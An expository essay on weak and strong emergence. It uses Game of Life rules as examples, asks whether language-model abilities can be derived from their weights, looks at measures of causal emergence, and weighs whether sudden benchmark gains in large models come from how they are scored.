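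The R pentomino has five live cells, only two more than the blinker, in a shape a little like the letter R. It grows irregularly, throwing off gliders and leaving debris behind, and it would grow forever if it kept producing gliders that nothing destroyed. Its growth stops after 1,103 steps. Apart from the gliders that have escaped, it leaves blinkers and unchanging patterns called still lifes in an area of 51 by 109 cells. As far as anyone knows, the only way to find out whether the growth stops is to run the pattern, so Bedau counts the end of its growth as weakly emergent.

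Even this derivation needs a short argument as well as simulation. Simulating 1,103 steps shows only what happens in those steps. To conclude that growth never resumes, one also needs the argument that still lifes never change and blinkers repeat. The simulation is indispensable because nobody knew beforehand that the pattern would reach a state to which that argument applies.

### Five rules on the same grid

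Bedau compares the Game of Life with four other rules. In all five, a cell's next state depends only on the cell and its eight neighbours. He names 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life after the number of live neighbours needed for birth and the number needed for survival.

| Rule | A dead cell becomes live if | A live cell survives if | Typical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| All Life | Always | Always | Every cell is live after one step |
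| Spreading Life | At least one neighbour is live | Always | Live squares grow until they merge |
| Game of Life | Exactly three neighbours are live | Two or three neighbours are live | Varies greatly with the starting pattern |
| 3-3 Life | Exactly three neighbours are live | Exactly three neighbours are live | Collapse to a few small, stable patterns |
| 2-2 Life | Exactly two neighbours are live | Exactly two neighbours are live | Disorder that spreads without end |

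Predicting All Life and Spreading Life requires no simulation. Under Spreading Life, a single live cell grows into a square that gains one cell on every side at each step. After n steps the square is 2n + 1 cells wide, so after 1,000 steps it contains 2,001², or 4,004,001, live cells. Neither rule produces anything weakly emergent, although both work through local interactions, as the Game of Life does.

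Bedau started the other three rules from the same random pattern, a square of 50 by 50 cells with 30% live. Under the Game of Life, the pattern kept changing for about 700 steps before settling into more than sixty still lifes and blinkers, plus a few departing gliders. Under 3-3 Life, only six small oscillating patterns and one still life remained by step 14. Under 2-2 Life, a disordered mass of live and dead cells, which Bedau calls "slime", had more than quadrupled by step 100 and was still spreading.

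Almost any other starting pattern gives the same kind of result under 3-3 Life and 2-2 Life. Bedau ran 2-2 Life from two patterns of 30 live cells that differed only in the position of one cell, and both produced similar slime after 50 steps. In the Game of Life, however, moving one cell can change everything that follows.

### Macro-laws

"3-3 Life collapses" and "2-2 Life spreads" are macro-laws, which are regularities in the behavior of a whole system that people find by observing many cases. Someone who has watched a dozen runs of 2-2 Life can confidently predict that the thirteenth will spread. But to predict which cells will be live at step 100, she still has to simulate all 100 steps.

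Bedau says that even indefinite growth in 2-2 Life is weakly emergent, although anyone with a little experience can predict it. They predict it from past runs, just as people know a rock can break a window because they have seen it happen. A derivation in Bedau's sense must be certain and use only the micro facts, so a macro-law cannot serve as a shortcut. A property can therefore be both weakly emergent and easy to predict, because weak emergence rules out only a shortcut from the micro facts to the exact outcome.

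Tabatabaei Ghomi (2022), in *Setting the Demons Loose*, argues more technically for a similar conclusion, that computational irreducibility makes prediction impossible only by the maximum standards. Such a standard would require, for example, predicting every cell at step 100 of 2-2 Life, rather than just whether the slime will be bigger.

Even the Game of Life, which has no single typical behaviour, has statistical macro-laws. Bedau considers whether a random pattern quickly spawns a glider, meaning one that appears within 100 steps and survives for at least twelve. One of his patterns had a glider emerging by step 26, while another had none by step 115. In general, nobody can tell which will happen without running the pattern. But one can estimate the probability for the next pattern by running many random ones and counting how many quickly spawn gliders, which most do.

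Unlike derivations, macro-laws are only as good as the sample of cases behind them, and they may fail as soon as the underlying rule changes. Bedau states the law of 3-3 Life without exceptions, but his support for it is observation, so a single starting pattern could refute it. The Game of Life becomes 3-3 Life if live cells with two live neighbours die instead of surviving, and with that small change, activity that would have lasted hundreds of steps quickly collapses. If the scaling laws of language models are macro-laws, the same limits would apply to them.

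### How anyone knows that there is no shortcut

Under Bedau's definition, whether something is weakly emergent is a matter of fact, but it is hard to establish. Showing that the R pentomino's fate is weakly emergent would require a proof that no shortcut exists, and Bedau says he knows of no such proof.

Conway proved that a large enough pattern in the Game of Life can carry out any computation that a computer can, using streams of gliders to carry signals and other patterns to process them. Alan Turing had already shown that no general procedure can determine, for every program, whether it will ever halt. So no general procedure can determine, for every pattern, whether it will ever settle down.

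This rules out a single shortcut that works for all patterns, but a particular pattern, such as the R pentomino, may still have its own. Simulation doesn't work for all patterns either, because a pattern that is still changing after a billion steps might settle at the next step or never.

Bedau has no proof, so he relies on what he calls empirical support. People have studied the R pentomino and found no way to work out its later states without simulating each step. This is decent evidence for a famous pattern in a simple game, but much weaker evidence for a system that few people have studied, where a shortcut may be unknown only because nobody has looked for one.

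Bedau also accepts that there is no sharp line between having a shortcut and lacking one. In the central case, the only derivation is a simulation that someone could feasibly finish. Emergence is slightly weaker when a shortcut exists in principle but people have to simulate in practice. It is slightly stronger when even the simulation would be infinite or too large to run. Whether a shortcut exists in principle matters less to a forecaster than to a metaphysician, because the forecaster has to simulate either way. If nobody can finish the simulation, the forecaster has only macro-laws to go on.

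### Surprise as the test

Chalmers's version avoids the problem of proof, because people can usually tell whether something surprised them. In *Thoughts on emergence* (1990), a post to an online discussion group, he says that emergence is "a psychological property". Whether a property counts as emergent depends partly on how interesting an observer finds it and how hard it is for that observer to deduce.

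Chalmers thinks emergent behaviour must be more than hard to deduce. The behaviour of a program written in COBOL, an old business language, is hard to deduce from the computer's circuits, but it seems less emergent than the behaviour of a neural network. His explanation is that a programmer deliberately puts the complexity into the COBOL program, whereas a neural network consists of simple units combined in simple ways. He therefore suggests that emergence, at its core, is complex and interesting behaviour that results from combining simple mechanisms in simple ways.

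He also offers a broader definition, in which emergent properties are interesting properties that the designer did not set out to produce. His example, from Douglas Hofstadter, is an operating system that becomes overloaded at around 35 users, although the number 35 appears nowhere in its design. This definition is close to the machine-learning use of "emergent" for abilities that developers did not explicitly train a model to have.

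Defining weak emergence by surprise is difficult because surprise fades. A glider surprises someone who has just learned the rule, but not someone who has watched gliders all afternoon, even though the glider is the same. Chalmers's later definition helps a little, because it suggests asking what someone would expect from the rule alone, without having seen its results. But the answer still depends on how clever that person is. Bedau's supercalculator might expect everything, and then nothing would be weakly emergent for it. On Bedau's definition, the fate of the R pentomino is weakly emergent even for the supercalculator, provided there is no shortcut.

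Bedau's and Chalmers's definitions classify the standard example, the glider, differently. A lone glider moves one cell diagonally every four steps, so after a million steps it has moved 250,000 cells. Anyone who has traced the first four steps can work out its later positions without simulating every step. The lone glider's motion is therefore not weakly emergent under Bedau's definition, although Chalmers uses gliders as a clear case of weak emergence. For Bedau, whether a messy pattern will produce a glider is weakly emergent.

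Bedau's definition includes things that hardly anyone finds interesting, such as the exact arrangement of cells in a patch of slime. In *Strengthening Weak Emergence*, Berenstain argues that this makes the definition too broad, because scientists don't use "emergence" to mean random disorder. She would also require the resulting state to be compressible, meaning that some description of it is shorter than a list of every cell.

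The extra condition excludes some random states but perhaps not the slime. After 50 steps, slime that grew from 30 live cells in a ten-by-ten square can cover an area of up to 110 by 110 cells, and listing every cell would take 12,100 entries. A much shorter description gives the rule, the hundred cells of the starting square and the number of steps. So the slime is compressible in Berenstain's sense, even though it looks random. As far as anyone knows, though, the work of computing the cells from that description can't be shortened.

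Bedau does not see the breadth of his definition as a fault. He thinks weak emergence is "the rule rather than the exception", and that it is scientists' job to find the few interesting cases among the many dull ones. This is reasonable, but it means that calling something weakly emergent in his sense gives very little indication of whether it matters.

According to Berenstain, Jessica Wilson objects that Bedau's definition concerns only knowledge. If a weakly emergent state is just an arrangement of its parts, the lack of a shortcut seems to be a fact about derivations and not about what exists. Wilson's own account of weak emergence compares causal powers and does not mention derivations. Bedau can fairly answer that the lack of a shortcut does not depend on anybody's mind, but he needs a further argument to show that weakly emergent things are also real causes.

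### Weak downward causation

A glider gun is a pattern that repeatedly produces gliders. Bedau describes a gun that fires every 46 steps and a single cell in the gliders' path, which he calls cell 17. Each time a glider passes, cell 17 is live for four steps and then dead for 42. The gun, a large pattern, causes this rhythm in a single cell, so this is downward causation.

The ordinary rule and cell 17's eight neighbours determine the cell's state at every step, unlike in the altered game with the ten-by-ten squares. The gun matters because it determines the states of those neighbours.

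Bedau argues that such causation is no more problematic than a traffic jam slowing down a car. The gun is nothing but cells, so it cannot break the rule that governs them. It also does not compete with them as a second cause, which is his answer to Kim's exclusion argument. There is no vicious circle either, because the gun affects only the states of cells at later times, not the cells from which it arose.

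One objection to this defence is that the cells cause everything that happens and the gun is just a convenient name. Bedau concedes that some cases are like that. If a messy pattern with no gun in it happens to emit six evenly spaced gliders, the stream is an accident, and the only explanation is the history of each cell. But if a gun emitted them, it would have produced six more had something destroyed the first six, and a gun built from different cells could have produced the same stream. The history of the individual cells leaves out both of these facts.

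Slime in 2-2 Life is perhaps a better example than the gun, because it survives almost any change to the starting pattern, while changing a single cell in the Game of Life can alter everything. Likewise, if a transit strike puts too many cars on the road, everyone will be late for work regardless of which cars they are. In such cases, Bedau sees an objective large-scale structure that a macro-law describes and a list of the parts would obscure. These are also the cases a forecaster can predict without the micro facts.

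### Bedau's case against strong emergence

Bedau grants that strong emergence is logically possible but objects that it is "uncomfortably like magic", because nothing explains why the whole's new power appears. A weakly emergent power also belongs to the whole, but a simulation shows exactly how it arises.

Bedau's second complaint is that scientists have no use for strong emergence. In 1997 he examined Timothy O'Connor's evidence for it, which came from Michael Polanyi's work on embryonic cells and Roger Sperry's work on consciousness. He found that philosophers kept citing the same papers, most about 25 years old, and concluded that there was no active research programme behind them. By contrast, he says, researchers who study complex systems constantly look for weakly emergent patterns.

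The second complaint shows that strong emergence has not been useful to scientists, which is weaker than showing that it doesn't exist. Bedau points out that a brute power would give them little to investigate even if it were real, and he says that people should accept strong emergence if good enough evidence turns up.

Bedau also accepts that weak emergence cannot account for consciousness, where Chalmers's case for strong emergence is strongest, until someone finds a reductive explanation of it. A property is weakly emergent only if someone could derive it from the micro facts, and nobody knows how to derive conscious experience from facts about neurons, even by simulating every one of them.

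## Could the abilities of a language model be strongly emergent?

The abilities of a language model are probably not strongly emergent. Everything a model outputs follows from facts about its parts, so its abilities don't seem to need any further law of nature. Chalmers took this view of neural networks in 1990, when he listed them beside the Game of Life as systems whose emergent properties are deducible, perhaps with great difficulty. Havlík disagrees, and thinks nobody could deduce a model's abilities from its neurons, even in principle.

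### Computing everything a model does

A trained network consists of numbers and instructions for combining them. Each neuron multiplies its inputs by its weights (the parameters on its connections), adds up the products, applies a simple function to the total and passes on the result. Language models also use a few other operations, all ordinary arithmetic. A computer works through the network one layer at a time and calculates a probability for every possible next token. It then picks a token, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

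Anyone with the weights, the text and the instructions could calculate a language model's next token with pencil and paper and get the same token as the computer. The largest GPT-3 model needs roughly two operations per parameter for each token, or 350 billion operations. At one operation per second, the first token would take about 11,000 years.

An ability is a pattern in these outputs. One could find out whether a model can add three-digit numbers by computing its answers for all 810,000 pairs and comparing them with the true sums. Some abilities also depend on facts outside the network, but those facts do not emerge from it. For example, whether a model correctly names Australia's capital depends on which city is the capital.

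The same reasoning applies to training. Someone with the data, the code and the seed (the number that fixes the random choices) could repeat every adjustment to the weights. They would then be able to see when an ability appeared, as well as what the finished model can do.

A neural network is therefore more like Broad's clock than like silver chloride as chemists understood it in 1925. A neuron follows the same rule in a network of ten neurons as in a network of ten billion. We also know how neurons combine, since one neuron's output becomes another's input.

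This argument depends on the assumptions that the hardware does the arithmetic its designers specified and that an ability consists only of facts about outputs. Rounding and sampling in real systems seem to cast doubt on the derivation.

Computers keep only a limited number of digits, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. Suppose a machine keeps three significant digits. If it adds 4 to 1,000, it rounds 1,004 back to 1,000, and adding another 4 still gives 1,000. But if it adds the two 4s first, it rounds 1,008 to 1,010. Different chips split up the work differently, and even a single chip may add numbers in a different order between runs. So the weights and the input alone may not determine the output. Deriving the output also requires the rounding rule and the order of operations, which are further facts about the parts.

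Sampling adds random numbers to the facts the derivation needs. Most chatbots draw each token at random, favoring the more probable ones, and a setting called temperature controls how often they choose less likely ones. The random numbers usually come from a formula that gives the same sequence whenever it starts from the same seed. Even if they came from a truly random physical source, someone could record them and use the record in the derivation. Bedau's definition allows this because his micro facts include the outcomes of chance events.

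A company may not have kept complete enough records to replay a training run exactly. This limits who can carry out the derivation, but the result still depends only on the parts.

### Havlík's case for irreducibility

Havlík accepts that a network with fixed weights is, in theory, deterministic. But he argues that a description of each neuron's activity gives us no satisfactory way, "in principle and even more so in practice", to deduce how the network generalises. He also thinks that knowing what a model can do does not reveal which neurons are active when it does it. He concludes that the two levels are "symmetrically irreducible".

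He is right that emergence in the part-whole sense does not depend on scale, since an ability would still have causes inside the network even if developers had only ever built large models. He is also right that knowing that a network has an ability does not tell us how the network produces it, but the same is true of a clock, since knowing that it keeps time does not tell us how many wheels it has.

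Whether a language model's abilities can be deduced from its neurons depends on what the description of the neurons includes. Nobody could deduce the abilities from a description that leaves out the connections and their weights, just as nobody could deduce the motion of a clock's hands from a box of loose wheels. This is why Broad included the arrangement of the parts in the description. If the description includes the weights, one can compute the model's outputs.

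Havlík's first piece of evidence is that neural networks are nonlinear. A series of linear layers can be replaced by a single layer. For example, a layer that doubles its input followed by a layer that triples it does the same as one layer that multiplies by six. Networks avoid this by applying a nonlinear function between layers, such as one that replaces every negative number with zero. Nonlinearity lets a network learn complicated patterns, but it also removes an obvious shortcut for working out what the network does. It doesn't prevent anyone from computing the result, since replacing a negative number with zero is very easy.

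He also cites Summers and Dinneen (2021), who found that changing one of a network's starting weights by about 10⁻¹⁰ could have as much effect as replacing all the weights with new random ones. Havlík compares this to the weather, where tiny differences in initial conditions grow into large ones. This sensitivity limits how far ahead forecasters can predict because they never know the exact state of the atmosphere. But someone replaying a training run can know every weight exactly. A strongly emergent ability would have to be unpredictable even with complete knowledge, so sensitivity to starting weights doesn't show that an ability is strongly emergent. Havlík himself says that chaotic systems are not indeterministic.

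Despite this sensitivity, abilities may be predictable even for someone with only approximate knowledge. Two networks can differ in almost every weight and still learn the same thing. For example, Llama 3, OLMo 2 and Gemma 2 all learned simple addition.

Havlík's third piece of evidence is grokking, in which a network first memorises its training examples and only much later, sometimes suddenly, scores better on new ones. He says that nobody could calculate such a jump in advance, yet the computer that trained the network calculated every step that led to it. If "in advance" means "without running the training", the jump is weakly emergent in Bedau's sense. Havlík cites Bedau's work on cellular automata as an analogy, although he prefers to say that a network's abilities can only be "realised" rather than simulated. Bedau's concept cannot support the claim that an ability is underivable in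 principle, because weakly emergent properties are derivable by definition.

Havlík also draws a comparison with physics. Some philosophers doubt that anyone has derived the laws of thermodynamics from the mechanics of molecules without borrowing from experiments on whole systems, and he suggests that the same may hold for networks. Even if it does, the difficulty lies in deducing general laws, which Chalmers distinguishes from deducing facts. Perhaps nobody can derive a scaling law from the arithmetic of neurons, but one could still compute the loss of each model on the curve.

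Some large-scale features of networks have a general derivation. *Emergent weight morphologies in deep neural networks* (2025) starts from the rules by which training updates individual weights and uses methods from condensed matter physics to derive how the weights behave collectively. It shows that a uniform arrangement of weights is unstable, so large-scale structures form during training. These are structures in the weights, not abilities such as addition, but they are a counterexample to the claim that macro-level features can never be derived analytically from the micro level.

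Havlík's evidence therefore supports practical difficulty, and perhaps the absence of a shortcut. It does not support irreducibility in principle.

### Emergence as a better description

Krakauer and colleagues require only that a new, shorter description be enough to predict the system, so an ability can meet their standard even if it is derivable from the system's details. They call such a description coarse-grained because it replaces many details with a few summary quantities.

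"Large Language Models and Emergence: A Complex Systems Perspective" distinguishes two ways for a system to become organised. In "knowledge-out" systems, such as crystals, complex structure results from many similar parts following simple rules. In "knowledge-in" systems, such as brains, economies and language models, the structure comes from a complex environment. Training adjusts each of a language model's parameters individually to fit a huge body of text, so much of the order in its behaviour may already have been in the text.

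This makes emergence harder to establish, though not impossible. Krakauer and colleagues accept that brains show emergence, even though brains also learn from their surroundings. But in the extreme case, a network could match every detail of its training data without forming any coarse-grained description. Researchers would have to look inside the network to find this out, because its behaviour alone would not reveal it.

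Krakauer and colleagues list five conditions and say that the term "emergence" typically applies when at least some of them hold.

| Condition | What it requires | What they find in neural networks |
|---|---|---|
| Scaling | Adding similar components produces a new organisation with a simpler description | Benchmark jumps do not show reorganisation; one image-network study is more persuasive |
| Criticality | A rapid change, such as a phase transition, produces an organisation with a new description | It is unclear that language models have distinct phases |
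| Compression | The system uses compressed internal representations to work better or more efficiently | A model trained on the board game Othello is a possible case |
| Novel bases | The system finds a small internal "alphabet" for encoding regularities | Little is known about this in language models |
| Generalisation | Capabilities from one task help to solve different ones | There is some evidence, but often nobody can rule out memorisation |

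Under scaling, they reject double descent, a popular candidate for emergence, because ordinary linear regression can show it too. In double descent, a network's loss on new data sometimes falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. They are more impressed by unpublished work in which Guth and Ménard find that the peak in the loss coincides with a qualitative change in the network's weights.

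They also doubt the comparison between benchmark jumps and phase transitions such as freezing. Temperature is a single quantity, whereas the "scale" of a language model refers to a vast number of interdependent parameters or a vast amount of text. A jump may also have an ordinary explanation that doesn't involve emergence. For example, a program that lacks one necessary piece of code will fail every test until somebody adds it, and then suddenly succeed.

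Their most interesting case is OthelloGPT, which researchers trained only on sequences of legal Othello moves, without showing it a board. They found that it had formed an internal representation of the board, which would count as compression even though nobody had compared models of different sizes. Later work suggested that the representation was closer to a large "bag of heuristics" than to a compact model. Krakauer and colleagues also think there is only weak evidence that the representation causes the model's predictions.

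They conclude that the evidence for emergent capabilities in language models is provocative but incomplete. They also regard emergent intelligence, which they define as solving a broad range of problems with a few adaptable concepts, as unproven in these models. Neither judgement bears on strong emergence, because a network's outputs would still follow from its weights even if researchers found a perfect short description of it.

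### Consciousness

One way to defend strong emergence in AI is to argue that facts about outputs are not all that matters. If Chalmers is right about consciousness, a conscious language model's experiences would be strongly emergent, because they would not follow from its weights or any other physical fact.

On the epiphenomenal view, however, these experiences would have no effects. Without them, the model would produce the same text, including any claim to be conscious, and get the same score on every benchmark. Its abilities would therefore not be strongly emergent, even though its experiences would be.

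The word "understand" can coherently be used to mean something that requires experience, and understanding in that sense would be strongly emergent if experience is. But no test that scores a model's answers could detect whether the model has experience, and forecasting its score would not require knowing this.

### Downward causation in a computer

One could also defend strong emergence by denying that the hardware always does the arithmetic its designers specified. If a chip multiplied correctly in every ordinary test but gave different products when running a network that was solving a chess problem, that would be real downward causation, as in the altered Game of Life with its ten-by-ten squares.

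Engineers could detect this by repeating the operations on another machine and comparing the results. Chips occasionally make errors, but no known pattern of errors depends on the subject of the text. Developers also move models from one kind of chip to another and expect the same behaviour apart from rounding differences. If an ability came from a special power of one chip's physical structure, developers would have no reason to expect it to remain after the move.

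Consciousness could matter here if it had physical effects. Some theories propose, for example, that it makes the quantum wavefunction collapse. If so, a conscious computer might depart from its specification, and the departure would be visible as a miscalculation. If there is no such miscalculation, downward causation isn't needed to explain any of the model's behaviour.

Experiments that edit a model's internal features may look like evidence of downward causation. Researchers can find a pattern of neuron activity that corresponds to a concept, strengthen it while the model runs, and change what the model writes. The concept belongs to the network as a whole, and changing it affects what individual neurons do afterwards.

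But the researcher strengthens the feature by changing the numbers that particular neurons pass on. Later neurons then respond to those numbers by their usual rule, and the feature never overrides the arithmetic. This is downward causation only in Bedau's weak sense, in which a glider gun controls the rhythm of a distant cell. Such an experiment can still be valuable, because it suggests that the feature is a real part of how the model works and not just a convenient label. Krakauer and colleagues want this sort of evidence for OthelloGPT.

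### Measures of causal emergence

Some researchers try to measure emergence. The neuroscientist Erik Hoel and his colleagues Larissa Albantakis and Giulio Tononi proposed a method called "causal emergence" in 2013. Hoel describes the original method and revises it in *Causal Emergence 2.0* (2025).

The original method compares a system's detailed states with groups of those states. Effective information is the number of bits that the current state at a given level would provide about the next one if the system were set to every state at that level equally often. Causal emergence occurs when a coarser level has more effective information than the detailed one.

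Suppose a system has four states. States 1, 2 and 3 each lead to state 1, 2 or 3 with equal probability, and state 4 always leads to itself. If we start the system in each state equally often, all four are equally likely at the next step, which is 2 bits of uncertainty. Knowing the starting state reduces the uncertainty to 1.58 bits in three cases and to zero in the fourth, for an average of 1.19. The effective information is the difference, 0.81 bits. If we group states 1, 2 and 3 together as A, then A always leads to A and 4 always leads to 4, so the starting state determines the next one. With these two starting states equally likely, the effective information is 1 bit, which is more than in the four-state description.

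Nothing in this example is strongly emergent, because we worked out the behaviour of A from the behaviour of states 1, 2 and 3. The gain also depends on how we choose the starting states. At the coarser level, we started the system in state 4 half the time instead of a quarter of the time. If we do the same at the detailed level, the information there is also 1 bit, and the gain disappears. Hoel acknowledges that critics have objected to assuming that the states are equally frequent.

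His new version scores each level by how reliably causes produce their effects and how distinct those effects are. In *Engineering Emergence*, Jansma and Hoel (2025) apply this score to a six-state system. The detailed description scores 0.63, a good grouping into three pairs 0.84, and a poor grouping at the same level 0.13. They say that the groupings are reducible to the detailed states but can still add to the system's "causal workings".

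Hoel defends this combination by separating causation from prediction. In theory, someone could predict what a thermostat will read from the positions of all the particles in the room. But he thinks the room's temperature is a better answer than those positions to the question of what caused the reading, because many other arrangements of particles would have produced the same one. Hoel may well be right about explanation, but he concedes that the detailed facts are enough for prediction, so his argument doesn't support strong emergence.

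Choosing the level with the most effective information can also mislead. *Generalized Emergence through Coarse-Graining* (2026) reports the criticism that this method does not account for errors introduced by grouping detailed states into coarse ones. Later methods therefore also require the coarse states to predict the detailed ones with a set accuracy.

Applying Hoel's method directly to a language model is infeasible. Jansma and Hoel assume that the probability of every transition is known, and count 4,140 ways to group just eight states. Two neurons with 16-bit outputs have more than four billion joint states. Researchers who study larger networks therefore tend to use statistics they can estimate from samples of activity.

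In *Claims of emergence in AI should be grounded in information decomposition*, Riedl and Rosas (2026) propose counting a system's behaviour as emergent only if it carries synergistic information, which is information that several parts provide together and none provides alone. For example, you can find out whether two tossed fair coins match by looking at both, but looking at only one gives you no information about whether they match.

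Properties that are synergistic in this sense can still be very easy to deduce. An XOR gate, a basic component of computer circuits, outputs 1 only when its two inputs differ, so it is as synergistic as the coins. Chalmers used this gate in 1990 as an example of something whose properties are an obvious consequence of its parts.

One of the tests that Riedl and Rosas describe uses a score called Ψ (psi). It takes a summary V of the whole system and measures how much information V carries about its own next value. It then subtracts the information that each part, taken separately, carries about that value:

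Ψ = I(Vₜ; Vₜ₊₁) − Σ I(Xₖ,ₜ; Vₜ₊₁)

Here I stands for shared information, Xₖ is the state of part k, and t is the time step. A positive Ψ means that the summary, V, predicts better than the separate contributions of the parts added together. But V cannot predict better than all the parts taken jointly, because it is calculated from them, so Ψ cannot detect strong emergence.

Ψ can still track how a network becomes organised. In *Emergent Generalization by Representation Learning in Artificial Neural Networks*, Rajpal and Goodman (2026) trained a small network to predict the next step of several mathematical systems, most of them chaotic. The network had 500 neurons with fixed random connections, followed by a narrow layer that learned. During training, the prediction error fell steadily, while Ψ fell to a minimum and then rose. Higher Ψ scores went with better predictions, including on systems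 the network had not seen in training.

This suggests that Ψ might reveal a change that does not show up in the error. But the network was far simpler than a language model, and the calculation captured only linear relationships. Rajpal and Goodman also say it is unclear whether networks need emergent representations to generalise.

There is also some evidence from language models. Riedl and Rosas report a study by Urbina-Rodriguez and colleagues, which examined attention heads, the components that combine information from different tokens. In several families of models, including Llama 3 and Qwen 3, synergy was concentrated in the middle layers. Networks with random weights showed no such pattern, so training must have produced it. Disabling the most synergistic heads harmed performance on complex tasks more than disabling the heads that mostly duplicated one another did. The study measured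 synergy only between pairs of components, because a full calculation was impractical.

The terms used in this research can make its claims sound stronger than they are. *The Causally Emergent Alignment Hypothesis* (2026), which studies agents that learn from rewards, includes a quantity called "downward causation" in its measure of causal emergence. The term refers to information that the whole system carries about the future of individual components. This quantity can be positive even when every component follows its own rule. *Partial Effective Information Decomposition for Synergistic Causality* (2026) describes causal emergence as a kind of compression, in which coarse variables absorb the synergy between detailed ones.

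The results also depend on what researchers choose to measure. A "part" of a language model could be a neuron, an attention head or a whole layer, and the theory has no rule for choosing among them. For instance, the synergy between the two coins disappears if we treat them as a single part, although the coins are the same. Riedl and Rosas therefore recommend justifying these choices and checking whether the result holds under other choices.

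## Are sudden gains in ability produced by the way they are scored?

Some of them are. A test that gives credit only for completely correct answers can make steady improvement look like a jump, and this probably explains much of GPT-3's sudden gain in arithmetic. But researchers have also found abrupt changes using scores that give partial credit. Even when the underlying improvement is smooth, it may be hard to predict when a model will become useful.

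### What Wei and colleagues found

For their 2022 paper, Wei and colleagues mostly plotted other researchers' published results in a common format. Their main graphs cover eight tasks and five families of models: OpenAI's GPT-3, Google's LaMDA and PaLM, and DeepMind's Gopher and Chinchilla. Each point is one model. The horizontal axis shows training compute on a logarithmic scale, and the vertical axis shows accuracy or a similar score.

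The eight tasks include arithmetic, unscrambling words, answering questions in Persian, and MMLU, a multiple-choice exam in 57 subjects. Four of them come from BIG-Bench, a collection of over 200 tasks that many researchers contributed. All eight curves have the shape that Wei and colleagues call emergent, flat at first and then rising. On MMLU, for example, models trained with about 10²² operations or fewer scored no better than chance, while models trained with 3 to 5 × 10²³ scored well above chance.

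Some of these curves have few points, since GPT-3 came in eight sizes and PaLM in only three. Wei and colleagues had no numerical cut-off for calling an ability emergent. Two of them worked together to classify all 210 BIG-Bench tasks by hand, and they admit that "near-random" leaves room for subjective judgement.

Wei and colleagues report that three-digit addition emerged in the GPT-3 model with 13 billion parameters and 2.3 × 10²² operations of training compute, although that model scored only about 8%, compared with 80% for the largest model. They report that four- and five-digit addition emerged at 175 billion parameters and 3.1 × 10²³ operations. The threshold also differed between model families. On BIG-Bench's arithmetic test, which includes subtraction and two-digit multiplication, GPT-3 rose above chance at 13 billion parameters and LaMDA at 68 billion.

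The best example of a failed prediction in "Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models" comes from Word in Context, a test of whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. The largest GPT-3 did no better than chance on it when given one example. OpenAI's researchers suggested that the model's architecture or training objective might be the cause, and proposed training a different kind of model of about the same size. Google then built PaLM without the major changes they had suggested, and the version with 540 billion parameters scored above chance.

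### How steady improvement can look like a jump

Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo argued in *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (2023) that sudden gains in ability come mainly from the researcher's choice of score. They start from the scaling law for loss and suppose that a model's loss on each token of the correct answer falls smoothly as the model grows. The probability p that the model gives to the right token is e⁻ˡᵒˢˢ, so p rises smoothly towards 1.

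Now suppose the correct answer is L tokens long and researchers score it by exact match, which gives credit only if the whole answer is right. If the model gets each token right with probability p, independently of the others, it gets all of them right with probability p multiplied by itself L times, or pᴸ. With ten tokens, this gives:

| Probability of each token being right (p) | Loss per token | Expected wrong tokens out of ten | Probability of an exact match |
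|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.69 | 5 | 0.1% |
| 0.7 | 0.36 | 3 | 3% |
| 0.9 | 0.11 | 1 | 35% |
| 0.97 | 0.03 | 0.3 | 74% |

Suppose a model gets each token of a ten-token answer right with independent probability p. Raising p from 0.5 to 0.7 adds only about 3 points to the exact-match score, while raising it from 0.7 to 0.9 adds 32, even though each change removes two wrong tokens on average. Someone who looked only at exact match would think the ability was absent at first and then suddenly appeared.

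The effect is stronger for longer answers. To get half of all answers right, a model must get each token right with probability 0.84 if answers have four tokens and 0.93 if they have ten. This may be why GPT-3 needed more parameters for five-digit sums than for three-digit ones, although longer sums are also harder in other ways.

The formula pᴸ is an approximation. Schaeffer and colleagues admit that the tokens are not independent, and they also use a single p for all questions. Suppose answers are ten tokens long, and p is 1 on half the questions and 0.8 on the other half. The average p is 0.9, so the formula predicts about 35% exact matches, but the model would get about 55%. Real curves may therefore be less steep than the formula predicts.

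This explanation does not apply to multiple-choice answers that are only one token long, but accuracy on those questions can still jump. If a question has two options and the model's probability for the right one rises from 0.49 to 0.51, its score on that question goes from 0 to 1. *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) describes the general case, in which a hidden score rises smoothly and a benchmark records only whether it has passed a threshold.

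A scoring threshold on each question doesn't by itself explain a jump on a whole benchmark. If models cross the threshold on different questions at different sizes, the average over thousands of questions will rise smoothly. The average rises sharply only if models cross it on many questions at about the same size. That is plausible when the questions are equally hard, but it is an extra assumption, which isn't required to explain jumps on long answers scored by exact match.

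### Tests that are too small

The size of the test also matters, because a model with low accuracy may score zero on a small test. Suppose a model's true accuracy is 0.1%, as in the top row of the table. It has a 0.999¹⁰⁰, or about 90%, chance of getting nothing right in 100 questions, and researchers who saw that score might conclude that the model could not do the task at all. They would need about 3,000 questions to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one correct answer.

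OpenAI's test of three-digit addition was quite good at detecting low accuracy. It had 2,000 sums, so a model with 0.1% accuracy would have scored zero only about 14% of the time. Other tests are far smaller. Wei and colleagues count a BIG-Bench task called "logical arguments" as emergent, although it has only 32 questions, each worth about three percentage points. They acknowledge that this may have made the results noisy.

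A small test can make the flat part of a curve look flatter than it is, but it can't produce a later rise to 80%. Schaeffer and colleagues therefore treat test size as a secondary cause, after the choice of score.

### Rescoring GPT-3's arithmetic

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation in three ways. They began with GPT-3 and its successor InstructGPT, because anyone could query them. In March 2023 they were available in four sizes, with 350 million, 1.3 billion, 6.7 billion and 175 billion parameters. After seeing two worked examples, each model multiplied pairs of two-digit numbers and added pairs of four-digit numbers.

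They then scored the same outputs in two ways. Under exact match, performance on problems with four- or five-digit answers rose sharply with model size. The second measure was token edit distance, the number of tokens one would have to add, delete or replace to correct the answer. In their mathematical model, this distance is roughly L(1 − p), the expected number of wrong tokens, so it should fall roughly linearly as p rises. Token edit distance improved much more steadily with model size, as they had predicted.

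When the test was enlarged with newly generated questions, even the smallest model's exact-match accuracy was above chance on both tasks. Accuracy fell roughly geometrically as answers got longer, as expected if the chance of getting all L tokens right is pᴸ, where p is the chance of getting each one right.

Berti and colleagues are not persuaded that scoring explains the sudden gains. They say that several of the supposedly smooth curves are irregular, and that nobody measured how well the mathematical model fits. They also object to token edit distance as a measure of arithmetic. If a model adds 4237 and 5487 and answers 2724 instead of 9724, its answer is one edit from correct but wrong by 7,000.

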